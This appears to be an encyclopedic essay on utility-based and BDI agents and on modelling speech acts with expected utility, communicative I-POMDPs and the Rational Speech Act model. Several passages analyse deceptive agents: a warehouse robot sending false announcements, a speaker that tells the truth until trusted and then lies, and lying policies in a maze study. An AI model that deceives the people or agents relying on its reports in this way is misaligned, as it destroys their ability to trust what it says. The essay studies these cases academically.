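# Belief-desire-intention agents, utility maximisation and reasoning about speech acts

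## Utility-based agents, mental states and speech acts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a thermostat, or a program that reads and sends messages. Textbooks commonly specify a rational agent by a single rule, that it should choose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average worth of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely it is. An agent specified this way is called a utility-based agent.

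The rule does not cover language, but people settle on plans, tell one another about them, make promises, and try to work out what others are trying to do when they speak. A different line of AI research has produced the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, an agent design that stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately and has rules for updating each. In *Communication Breakdown?* (2017), the computer scientist Rodger Kibble asks whether a utility-based agent can reason about its own and others' speech acts (things done in speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising), or whether its designers must first rebuild it. Kibble thinks the answer is "not immediately clear".

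### From reflexes to utilities

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the leading AI textbook, begin with a performance measure, a standard of success that outside observers set for the agent. An ideal rational agent does whatever it can expect to score best on that measure, given everything it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designers built in. Whether an action is rational therefore depends on its expected result rather than its actual one. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner has not acted irrationally. A man who crosses a busy road without looking has acted irrationally, because looking first would have improved his prospects. Rationality therefore includes acting to gain information.

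The chapter then builds up four types of agent, using an automated taxi as the example. A simple reflex agent follows condition-action rules and responds only to what it perceives now, so it brakes when it sees the car in front braking. This fails when something important is out of sight, such as a car in the next lane when the driver is not checking the mirror. A model-based reflex agent addresses this by keeping an internal record of the world, which it updates using its knowledge of how other cars move and what its own manoeuvres do.

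Neither of these can decide which way to turn at a junction, since that depends on where the passenger wants to go. A goal-based agent has a description of the situation it should bring about and looks ahead for actions that lead there. It is also easier to correct. If it starts to rain, the agent only has to update its knowledge of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes accordingly. With a reflex agent, somebody would have to rewrite many rules.

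Goals sort outcomes only into good and bad, though, and many routes reach the destination. Some are quicker, some safer, some cheaper. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how desirable it is. The numbers settle trade-offs between conflicting goals such as speed and safety. They also let the agent weigh the importance of a goal against its chance of reaching it. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

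EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent does *a*, and U(*s*) is that outcome's utility.

Suppose the passenger has a train to catch. The motorway gives an 80% chance of arriving early (utility 10) and a 20% chance of a jam and a missed train (utility 0). The back roads will certainly get the passenger there just in time (utility 7). The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, compared with 7 for the back roads, so the taxi takes the motorway. If a traffic bulletin cuts the chance of a clear motorway to 60%, the motorway's expected utility drops to 6 and the taxi should switch to the back roads. The bulletin is a piece of language that changes the taxi's decision by changing the probabilities, while the utilities stay the same.

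Russell and Norvig list "talk to passenger" among the taxi's actions, along with steering, accelerating and braking, and give it a microphone as one of its sensors. They do not explain there what sort of action talking is.

### Choice over time

Most agents make many choices in a row, and the usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

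Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Decision Processes*, illustrate this with Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying brings the larger immediate reward whether Sam is healthy (10 against 7) or sick (2 against 0). But when Sam is sick, relaxing gives a 50% chance of being healthy the next weekend, and partying only 10%. If each weekend counts for 0.8 as much as the one before it, the best of the four possible policies is to party when healthy and relax when sick. For a sick Sam, relaxing is worth 23.81 over the long run and partying 22.0. Calculating these long-run values is enough to make Sam give up a reward now for later ones, without a separate faculty of resolve.

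In an MDP the agent always knows which state it is in, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives only observations, which may be ambiguous or wrong. It therefore keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. Its policy gives an action for every belief state.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each non-goal cell. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall at either end of the row blocks its movement, it stays where it is. After the move, it does not see the goal. By the rules of probability, its belief state is now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for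 the second and fourth.

A lost robot might benefit from reading a map, looking for a landmark or asking somebody the way. Kaelbling and colleagues treat these acts like any other. Stopping to ask takes time and energy but yields observations, and the robot compares it with moving on by the same calculation it uses to compare one move with another.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In everyday speech, a belief is something a person takes to be true, a desire is something the person wants, and an intention is something the person has settled on doing. A person can easily want to do something without intending to do it. For example, someone may want to go to the cinema and also want to finish a piece of work, believe there is time for only one, and decide on the work. The person may still want to see the film just as much, but has made the decision and can tell a colleague to expect the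 work in the morning.

A utility-based agent's probabilities and utilities loosely resemble beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* even calls the subject as much a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice. But a probability of 0.7 is neither belief nor disbelief in the ordinary sense, and a utility function settles trade-offs that a person's desires leave open. BDI systems don't avoid this problem just by using the everyday words, since their "beliefs", as Kibble points out, are data structures that represent some aspects of the world.

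Intention is harder to match to a part of a utility-based agent. The closest match is a policy, since it fixes what the agent will do. But a policy fixes an action for every state, including states that will never arise, and the expected-utility rule gives no weight to an action just because the agent chose it earlier. It is disputed whether utility-based agents therefore lack something, and the best-known argument that they do is the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning.

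### What a speaker does

The modern study of speech acts began with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures were published in 1962 as *How To Do Things with Words*. In one of his examples, a man says "Shoot her!", and Austin distinguishes three acts. The locutionary act is uttering words that have a certain meaning and refer to a certain woman. In saying them, the man also urges, advises or orders his hearer to shoot, which is the illocutionary act. Most later writers simply call this the speech act. By saying them, he may also persuade the hearer, or get the hearer to shoot. This is the perlocutionary act, and the persuasion or the shooting is its perlocutionary effect.

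A hearer can understand the words and still not know which act the speaker has performed. "It is going to charge" may be a warning or a plain statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers say that such acts have the same content but differ in force.

The line between the act and its effect is less obvious, and Austin offers a rough test for it. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that", but cannot convince someone by saying "I convince you that". Austin also treats the obligation created by a promise as belonging to the act rather than its effects, because the obligation arises by convention, while the hearer's surprise or compliance is a causal consequence. The act still depends partly on the hearer, since a speaker has not warned an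 audience that didn't hear the words or didn't take them in the right way.

Speech acts can also go wrong in ways specific to them. If someone without authority announces a ship's name, the act misfires and the ship is not named. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still made a promise, but an insincere one. And unlike a punch, a promise can later be taken back if the other party allows it.

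Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) sorts these acts into five classes, mainly by three features: the point of the act, such as getting the hearer to do something; the state of mind the speaker expresses, sincerely or not; and the direction of fit between words and world. Searle illustrates direction of fit with a shopper and a detective who end up with identical lists. The shopper's purchases should match his list, so the world has to fit the words. The detective writes down what the shopper buys, so his words have to fit the world. If both lists say bacon but the shopper bought pork chops, the detective can fix his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't.

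| Class | Point | Example | Direction of fit | State expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | To commit the speaker to something's being so | "I state that it is raining" | Words to world | Belief |
| Directives | To get the hearer to do something | "I order you to leave" | World to words | Want |
| Commissives | To commit the speaker to a future action | "I promise to pay you the money" | World to words | Intention |
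| Expressives | To express a feeling about something already taken as fact | "I apologize for stepping on your toe" | None | Varies: regret, gratitude, pleasure |
| Declarations | To make something so by saying it | "I appoint you chairman" | Both | None |

Questions are directives in this scheme, since the speaker is trying to get the hearer to answer. Declarations nearly always require an institution, such as a company or a court, in which the speaker holds the right position.

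As the last column shows, representatives express belief and directives express wants. A utility-based agent has at least rough counterparts to both. Commissives express intention, for which it has no obvious counterpart, so if reasoning about speech strains the utility-based design, promises are a likely source of the strain.

### Extension and redesign

Speech act theory appeals to agent designers because it treats talk as a kind of action, and designers already have theories of action. Traum makes this point in *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents* and adds that communication needs a more expressive logic of action than classical planning research needed for its simple one-agent worlds, because several agents may act at once and their actions may fail. How much a designer would have to change remains open, and there are three degrees of change.

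The mildest option is to add actions, observations or states without changing the specification. For example, a designer gives the taxi a loudspeaker, lets it register what passengers say, and includes the passengers' beliefs among the facts it is uncertain about. The agent still updates its probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

A larger change is to add a component with its own rules, such as a store of intentions with rules about when the agent may drop one and which options it should ignore until then. The component needs its own rules to count as a larger change, because a faster method of finding the action with the highest expected utility changes the program but not the specification. Similarly, Russell and Norvig note that a calculator can find square roots from a huge table or from a few lines of code and behave the same way.

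The most far-reaching change is to the standard of rational action. Under the new standard, an agent might always choose the best action and still not be rational, for instance because it could not defend what it had said when challenged.

Throughout, "extension" means adding actions, observations or states, and "redesign" means adding a component with its own rules or changing the standard. The distinction does not depend on the amount of work. A model of everything a passenger might believe could take years to build and would still be an extension, while a rule against reconsidering a plan would be a redesign, though it might take only ten lines of code.

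### The pallet at dock 3

Consider two robots in a warehouse. One of them, the carrier, tells the other, the loader: "I will bring the pallet to dock 3 by noon." The loader puts pallets onto trucks. It can wait at dock 3 or go and do something else. Depending on the job, it might need to work out any of the following:

- which pallet the carrier means, if there are several;
- whether the message is a forecast, a report of the carrier's present plan, or a promise (Austin contrasts strictly promising with "only announcing a vague intention");
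- whether the carrier believes what it says, or sent the message only to keep other robots away from the dock;
- how likely the pallet is to arrive by noon, given the carrier's battery, the traffic in the aisles and its past record;
- whether the carrier would drop the delivery if a more valuable job came up at eleven, and whether it would then send word;
- what the carrier wants the loader to do, such as clear a space, which the sentence does not mention;
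- whether the carrier now owes the loader a delivery, who could release it from the debt, and what the loader may demand if noon passes and no pallet has come.

The chance of arrival by noon is an ordinary probability, so a utility-based loader can weigh waiting against other work without any change to its design. The debt is harder to reduce to probabilities about what the carrier will do and what will happen to it if it fails. The carrier could owe the delivery even if it were certain never to make it and nobody would ever penalise it.

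## The view that speaking is one more action for a utility maximiser

When the carrier announces its delivery to dock 3, it performs an action and the loader makes an observation. The case against redesign is that a utility-based agent already has rules for both. The carrier can choose what to send by expected utility, as it chooses a route, and the loader can treat the message as evidence about where the pallet will be, as it would a camera image.

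This approach also assigns a value to a message. Suppose waiting at the dock is worth 10 to the loader if the pallet comes by noon and 0 if it doesn't, while another job is sure to be worth 6. With no news, the loader thinks the pallet has a 0.5 probability of coming by noon, so waiting is worth 5 and it takes the other job. Suppose the carrier makes its announcement nine times in ten when it is going to deliver, and one time in ten when it isn't. After an announcement, the loader's probability rises to 0.9 and waiting is worth 9. After silence, the probability falls to 0.1 and the loader takes the other job for 6. Announcement and silence are equally likely, so the loader can expect 7.5 instead of 6. The extra 1.5 comes entirely from better decisions. If the other job were worth 9.5, the loader would take it whatever it heard, and the announcement would be worth nothing.

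Researchers have built this idea into multi-agent planning since the early 2000s, often using the decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents act on separate observations but share one reward. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) divides each agent's actions into environment actions and communicative actions. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a version in which each agent can send a message after its physical action. Sending one reduces the shared reward, and all the other agents then receive an extra observation. A designer can translate any such problem into an ordinary Dec-POMDP. But agents that share a reward have no motive to mislead each other, so these models leave out much of what makes speech hard to interpret.

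### Modelling another agent

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz's *How to Do Things with Words: A Bayesian Approach* (2020) drops the shared reward and gives the most complete version of the view. It builds on the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005. In an I-POMDP, an agent has beliefs about interactive states, each of which pairs a state of the world with a model of the other agent. The model contains the other agent's beliefs and its "frame", which is everything else about it, such as its possible actions, sensor accuracy and reward function.

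The other agent's beliefs may be about the first agent, so the models nest. Where S is the set of physical states and Θₖ the set of models of level k, the interactive states are

IS₀ = S, IS₁ = S × Θ₀, IS₂ = S × Θ₀ × Θ₁,

and so on. A level-0 loader has probabilities only about pallets and docks. A level-1 loader also has probabilities about what the carrier believes about pallets and docks, and a level-2 loader about what the carrier thinks the loader believes. Each chain of models stops at a finite level, so that a computer can work through it. One consequence is that no agent can represent another as a deeper reasoner than itself. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) responds by giving shallow reasoners a detector for anomalous behaviour.

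Gmytrasiewicz uses a well-known puzzle to show what nesting is for. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: May 15, 16 or 19; June 17 or 18; July 14 or 16; August 14, 15 or 17. She tells Albert the month and Bernard the day. Albert says that he doesn't know the date, but knows that Bernard doesn't either. He couldn't be sure of that if the month were May or June, because Bernard might then have been told 19 or 18, which each occur only once in the list. Bernard says that he now knows the date, which rules out the 14th, since it occurs in both remaining months. Albert says that he now knows too, so the month must be July, where only the 16th is left. Neither of them names a date, so a listener can work it out only by modelling what they believe about each other.

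*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) notes that each agent's decision problem in an I-POMDP is still a standard, though large, POMDP. The states are more complicated, but the agent chooses among actions by the same rule as in any other POMDP.

### Adding messages

Gmytrasiewicz's communicative I-POMDP has seven parts, ⟨IS, A, M, Ω, T, O, R⟩. From the loader's side they are:

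| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IS | Interactive states | Where the pallet is, and what the carrier believes and wants |
| A | Physical actions | Waiting, driving, lifting |
| M | Messages to send or receive | "Pallet at dock 3 by noon: probability 0.9" |
| Ω | Observations | Camera images |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the actions | The chance that the carrier gets through the aisles |
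| O | Probability of each observation, given the state and actions | The reliability of the camera |
| R | Reward for states, actions and messages sent | The worth of a loaded truck, less the cost of transmitting |

The model adds only M, the set of messages, to an I-POMDP. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari (2019) point out in *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* that removing the messages turns the model back into an I-POMDP, and removing the other agents as well turns it into an ordinary POMDP.

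Each message is a probability distribution over some of the things an agent can have beliefs about, including its own future actions and the other agent's beliefs. Silence also counts as a message and may be informative. An agent need not send what it actually believes. The other agent takes the message into account when updating its beliefs, but the sender cannot set those beliefs directly or change the physical state by speaking.

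How should the listener update? Gmytrasiewicz's example is a friend, Joe, who checks the weather in Palo Alto and reports 45 degrees Fahrenheit when you expected about 60. Joe's app may be set to Chicago, or Joe may be a prankster. In simplified form, the update is

P(s, θ′ | m) ∝ P(m | θ′) × P(θ′ | o, θ) × P(o | s, θ) × P(s, θ).

Here s is the state of the world, θ is the listener's model of the speaker before the speaker observed anything, o is what the speaker observed, θ′ is the model afterwards, and m is the message. Reading from the right, the factors are the listener's prior belief, the accuracy of the speaker's information (the app), how the speaker's beliefs respond to that information, and the chance that a speaker with those beliefs would send this message (the prank). Gmytrasiewicz calls the last factor the speaker's sincerity.

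The full update also covers physical actions, the listener's own observations and the passage of time:

b′(s′, θ′) = α Σ b(s, θ) Σ P(m, aⱼ | θ) × Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) × T(s, a, s′) × Σ τ(θ, θ′) × Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ).

The three sums run over the previous interactive states, the other agent's possible actions aⱼ, and its possible observations oⱼ. The letter a stands for both agents' actions, and α scales the results so that they add up to one. As part of its own update, the listener simulates the update of the other agent, the speaker, to find τ. The term τ is 1 if the speaker, starting from the beliefs in θ, would arrive at those in θ′ after its action, its observation and the messages it sent and received, and 0 otherwise.

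To estimate sincerity, the listener assumes that the speaker is roughly rational. A speaker described by θ sends message m and performs action a with probability

P(m, a | θ) = exp(λU(m, a)) / Σ exp(λU(m′, a′)),

where U is the expected utility to the speaker and the sum covers all its options. This formula is known as a softmax. If λ is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and as λ grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. With λ = 1 and two options, a speaker picks the one worth 2.2 more about nine times in ten. That could be where the carrier's nine-in-ten record came from.

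Suppose, though, that the loader sees a 20% chance that the carrier only wants to keep other robots away from the dock, and that such a carrier would announce a delivery 90% of the time whether or not one was coming. An announcement now raises the probability of a delivery from 0.5 to 0.78 rather than to 0.9. Waiting is still the better choice, at 7.8 against 6. The loader's suspicion also rises, from 20% to 31%, because a deceptive carrier announces deliveries more often than an honest one. If the suspicion had started above 62.5%, the loader would have ignored the message. The calculation uses no maxim of trust or separate mechanism for detecting lies, though Gmytrasiewicz leaves a proper study of deception to later work.

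The last step is the choice of what to say. The value of the agent's position is given by a Bellman equation, which defines the worth of a belief state by the worth of the belief states that may follow it:

U(b) = max over (m, a) of { R(b, m, a) + γ Σ P(m′, o | b, a) × U(b′) }.

R(b, m, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from sending m and doing a. The sum covers the messages m′ and observations o that may come back, b′ is the belief state that each would produce, and γ discounts future rewards. A message that carries no penalty and pleases nobody adds nothing to the immediate reward, so its value lies in the second term. Joe's prank has an immediate reward, since he enjoys seeing his friend in a winter coat on a warm day, but his friend may never believe him again. An agent that plans far enough ahead may be honest for this reason alone.

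Gmytrasiewicz proves that value iteration, the standard method for solving such equations, converges to a unique answer here, as it does for POMDPs. This supports the claim that the model is an extension, because the existing theory of planning and the existing rule of choice both still apply.

### Two agents and a tiger

In a small game that illustrates the model, two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. On each turn an agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. Listening produces a growl from the tiger's side 60% of the time. Opening a door resets the game, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

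Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After n growls, all from the left, the probability is 1/(1 + (2/3)ⁿ), which gives 0.60 after one growl, 0.69 after two, 0.77 after three and 0.94 after seven. Gmytrasiewicz follows one possible run in which the agents are sincere, know each other's payoffs, and report their beliefs from step 2 onwards:

| Step | Growls the agent has heard | Partner's reported probability | Growls' worth of evidence | Agent's belief that the tiger is on the left |
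|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | None | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.94 |

Alone, the agent would reach 0.94 only at step 8.

At step 4, the partner's figure of 0.77 is based on three growls, but the agent itself reported one of these at step 2, and the partner had already reported another. Only the third is new to the agent. An agent that treated the message as three new growls would jump to 0.94 a step early, on evidence it did not have. The Bayesian update avoids this without a special rule because the agent keeps track of how its partner came to believe what it reports.

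The agent still has to decide when to open the right-hand door. The payoffs depend on what both agents do. If both open the door to the gold, each gets 20, and if both open the door to the tiger, each loses 50. Opening different doors costs each of them 100. If one opens a door while the other listens, each gets 9 for the gold or loses 101 for the tiger, and if both listen, each loses 2. The expected payoffs for a single turn are then:

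| Partner's action | Agent's action | Belief 0.77 | Belief 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | Listens | −2 | −2 |
| Listens | Opens right | −16.3 | 2.4 |
| Opens right | Listens | −16.3 | 2.4 |
| Opens right | Opens right | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| Opens left | Listens | −75.7 | −94.4 |
| Opens left | Opens right | −100 | −100 |

At a probability of 0.77, the agent does best to copy its partner. Opening the door would be better if the partner were sure to open it too, but the agent's model predicts that the partner will listen, so the agent listens. At 0.94, opening is better whether the partner listens or opens the same door. If the partner listens, opening becomes the better choice only above 0.9, so 0.88 is not quite enough at step 4. If the partner opens the left door, the turn goes badly whatever the agent does. The messages make that less likely, because each agent uses them to learn where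 the tiger is and what its partner is about to do.

The example is favourable, because if the tiger is on the left, the chance that all seven growls come from the left is only about 3%. Gmytrasiewicz does not report an average gain over many games. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Kakarlapudi, 2021) reports simulations in which agents that planned their messages in a communicative I-POMDP coordinated better at fighting wildfires and earned higher rewards than the baseline models.

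### Meaning more than the words say

Hearers often take a speaker to mean more than the sentence itself means. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, though it would also be true if everyone had left. The philosopher Paul Grice called such suggestions conversational implicatures, and explained that hearers infer them by assuming the speaker is cooperating. If implicatures required special rules of conversation, a utility-based agent would have to acquire those rules from somewhere. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, instead derives implicatures from the speaker's expected utility. Gmytrasiewicz takes from RSA the idea of treating speakers as approximate maximisers.

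RSA has three layers. A literal listener L₀ hears an utterance u and rules out every state s in which u is false. A speaker S₁ prefers utterances that would lead this listener to the true state, after allowing for any cost of speaking. A pragmatic listener L₁ asks which state would have led such a speaker to choose u:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(λ(log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)))

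L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

*Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013) uses a game with three faces. Face 1 has a moustache, face 2 has a moustache and glasses, and face 3 has glasses and a hat. The speaker has one face in mind and may use one word. If the word is "glasses", the literal listener gives faces 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each.

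With λ = 1 and no costs, a speaker describing face 3 says "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third, because "hat" would lead the literal listener to the right face with probability 1 and "glasses" with probability 0.5. For face 2, "moustache" and "glasses" work equally well, so the speaker uses each half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares 1/2 for face 2 with 1/3 for face 3 and assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the word now weakly suggests "and no hat". If the speaker chooses more carefully, with λ = 4, the probability of face 2 rises to 0.89.

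Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky obtained the same kind of inference from planning agents. Their speaker and listener are Dec-POMDP agents that receive a shared reward only if the listener picks the right face. The speaker always chooses the best word, and a listener that models this speaker ends up assigning each word to exactly one face, so the implicature is a by-product of maximising that reward.

Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013) tried this over a series of moves in a companion study from the same year, *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*. Two agents searched a maze for the ace of spades, and both had to reach it within 50 moves. One type of agent could use incoming messages but never spoke. The other kept an estimate of its partner's beliefs and could say "top", "bottom", "left", "right" or "middle". Across 500 starting positions, pairs of silent agents succeeded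 84.4% of the time, mixed pairs 87.2% and pairs of speaking agents 90.6%.

Nobody had programmed the speakers to be truthful. Early in the computation, some candidate policies had the speaker lie about where the card was. These policies confused the partner and received less reward, so truthful ones replaced them. An agent that found the card in the lower left corner learned to alternate between "left" and "bottom", which made up for its small vocabulary. These results date from 2013 and depend on heavy approximation, but they show that when agents' interests coincide, some of Grice's maxims can emerge from maximising reward without being built in.

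### How well the speech model has held up

RSA has since become a standard tool in the study of language. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) reports that it has had broad success in experiments on implicature, reference and colour words, but that its application to natural conversation is still at an early stage. Models that plan several utterances ahead have been tested even less with people. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) uses an RSA planner that chooses a series of alerts for a listener whose beliefs change as events unfold. Earlier planners of this kind had been tested only on simulated listeners, which don't account for the possibility that the speaker has overlooked something.

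Ho, Korman and Griffiths (2019), in *The Computational Structure of Unintentional Meaning*, start from a story in which Paul hangs new curtains and his friend Lisa calls them horrible. Their model rewards a speaker for changing the hearer's beliefs, here about how the curtains look to Lisa and about Paul's taste. The remark should lower Paul's opinion of his own taste either way, but Lisa could have expected this only if she had seen him put the curtains up. The remark is an insult if she had, and otherwise a blunder. One hundred people read stories of this kind, and their judgements largely agreed with the model. They rated the hearer's hurt about the same whether or not both characters had seen the same events, but thought the speaker more likely to have expected it when they had. About a third of the participants misremembered who knew what, although excluding them did not change the pattern.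 In the model, a record of who saw what and an estimate of what the speaker values are enough to distinguish an insult from a blunder.

*(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that a standard RSA listener can never reach a reading that the words literally exclude. In the game above, the listener could never take "glasses" to refer to face 1, however many steps of reasoning it used. The basic model therefore can't explain how a listener understands someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm. The revised version adds a set of rhetorical strategies, such as irony, and lets the listener infer which one the speaker is using.

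Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, identify a harder case, taken from the philosopher G. E. Moore: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Suppose it is raining and a speaker is unaware of it. Of the four situations they consider, Moore's sentence is true in two, including hers, while "It is raining" is true in three. A speaker who cares only about truth and informativeness should prefer Moore's absurd sentence to the plain one, because it rules out more situations.

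Zheng and colleagues repair the model by replacing the truth term in the speaker's utility with a term for what the norms of the act permit. One norm is to assert only what one has justification for, and a different norm covers acts such as reading aloud. The speaker then picks the most informative permitted sentence. Formally this is still maximisation, because breaking the norm has infinitely low utility. But the norm comes from outside the model, since nothing in the model explains what a speaker would lose by breaking it. A defender of the view would have to derive that loss from something else, such as the value of being believed next time.

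The same study tested whether language models interpret speakers as RSA describes. Zheng and colleagues asked 12 models what a speaker would say in each of 12 situations, and separately asked which situations a listener should infer from Moore's sentence. Most models' answers as listeners did not match their own answers as speakers. With step-by-step reasoning, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, by their own answers as speakers, the sentence would not have been used, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning suggests that they recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. Most of them still identified the sentence as odd, so a system can get this judgement right without the inference that RSA attributes to listeners.

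### Where literal meaning comes from

All these models assume a listener who already knows what the words mean. RSA begins with a table of which words are true of which faces. The designers of the maze study estimated the meanings of "top" and "left" from how people had used them. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that it is unclear what role, if any, a literal listener has in Grice's account, and that a speaker who plans for one is naive rather than pragmatic.

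The problem is sharper in the communicative I-POMDP, because the chain of nested models has to end with an agent that has no model of the speaker. Such an agent can't ask why the speaker sent the message. Gmytrasiewicz gives it a simple rule for mixing the message m into its belief b:

new belief = (1 − β)b + βm,

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far it relies on messages. This is not Bayesian updating, as Gmytrasiewicz acknowledges, and the two can give very different answers. Take an agent in the tiger game that has heard two growls from the left and believes 0.69, and then receives the message "0.60". A Bayesian listener recognises that its partner has heard a growl too, and moves up to 0.77. The mixing rule can only produce something between 0.60 and 0.69, so agreement from a second witness makes the agent less confident.

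In *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023) explain why communication at every level depends on the lowest one. If a level-0 agent can't use messages, a level-1 agent has no incentive to send it any. They therefore let the level-0 agent learn what messages indicate by counting how often each one arrives in each state.

The simplest example has two states, plus and minus, and two messages with the same names. The agent's sensor is 85% accurate. The agent starts by giving equal probability to messages matching the state always, half the time or never. It then observes plus and hears "plus". It now believes the state is plus with probability 0.85, the same as it would from the sensor alone. But the probability of "always" has risen to 0.57, and that of "never" has fallen to 0.10. The word "plus" now has some meaning for the agent, because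 if the state were reset at random and the agent heard "plus" without looking, it would believe the state was plus with probability 0.73.

In simulations, the agent learned roughly the right message frequencies within 30 steps. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz warn that a cleverer agent might exploit the learner by telling the truth until it is trusted and then lying, but they did not test this. The repair still counts in favour of the view. The 2020 mixing rule was a small redesign because it had its own rule for updating, and counting messages with Bayes' rule makes that component an extension again.

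The philosopher David Lewis had given a more general reply in *Convention* (1969), long before these models. In a signalling game, a sender sees the state of the world and a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a signal, the receiver acts on it, and both gain if the act suits the state. In a tiger game, for example, the sender might see the tiger and have a red and a blue lamp. If the sender lights red for a tiger on the left and blue for one on the right, and the receiver always opens the opposite door, they find the gold every time. Neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, so two utility maximisers have good reason to carry on. Red now means that the tiger is on the left, although nobody assigned it that meaning. This code is a convention because the opposite one would have worked equally well.

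Lewis's set-up shows how meaning could rest only on states, acts and payoffs, but it does not guarantee that agents will arrive at a code. If the receiver ignores the lamps, the sender gains nothing by using them consistently, and if the sender lights them at random, the receiver gains nothing by watching. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz describe the same deadlock. Learning can help agents escape it, and current research still uses set-ups like Lewis's. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025), for instance, an information agent has a policy for sending free messages, and a control agent acts on those messages and its own observations.

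A lamp code has one signal for each whole state, but the carrier's sentence combines words for a pallet, a dock and a time, and the loader has to understand combinations it has never received before. Simple signalling games don't explain how it can. An engineer can avoid the problem by writing the meanings of messages into the model, just as they would write in the accuracy of a camera. This extends the model and is enough for building an agent that uses a given language, but it does not explain how the language came to mean anything.

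### Computing the best message

Reasoning with nested models takes a lot of computation. Gmytrasiewicz calculates that an agent considering up to k models of the other agent at each of l levels has to solve kˡ POMDPs, which is 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Over a fixed number of steps, solving a communicative I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and the known exact methods for the hardest of these take exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case exactly. Dec-POMDPs with a finite number of steps are NEXP-complete, so they can't be solved exactly in polynomial time.

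The maze game has 12,326,391 states, because the two players and the card can each be on any of 231 squares. To reduce the computation, Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues grouped the squares into 16 regions, assumed that the partner did not model the speaker in return, and kept one averaged estimate of the partner's beliefs instead of tracking every possibility.

Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, simplify the problem differently. Their observer only watches, both sides can see the state of the world, and the acting agent knows what kind of observer it has. They prove that this is a special case of the communicative I-POMDP, and that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is still PSPACE-complete. In one example, an agent in a maze is heading for one of five coloured shapes and wants the observer to know which. It first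 moves north-east, which makes two of the five unlikely, then sends "green" and later "square", which leaves one. Sending "green" at the start would have left an extra candidate, so the agent uses messages for what its movements can't show. But the observer interprets messages using a fixed error rate and doesn't consider what the speaker stands to gain, so the simplified model no longer accounts for sincerity. Miura and Zilberstein have yet to test their observer models on people.

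These results limit what an agent can compute, whereas the restriction on what a message can contain is part of the specification itself. In the 2020 framework, every message is a probability distribution, and Gmytrasiewicz leaves questions, imperatives and messages about the past to later research. The extensions by Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz and by Miura and Zilberstein do not add them. The carrier's sentence would enter the model as, say, a 0.9 probability that the pallet will be at dock 3 by noon. A forecast and a promise could both have that same content, and the message would include nothing else to distinguish them.

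## The view that an agent needs intentions as separate states

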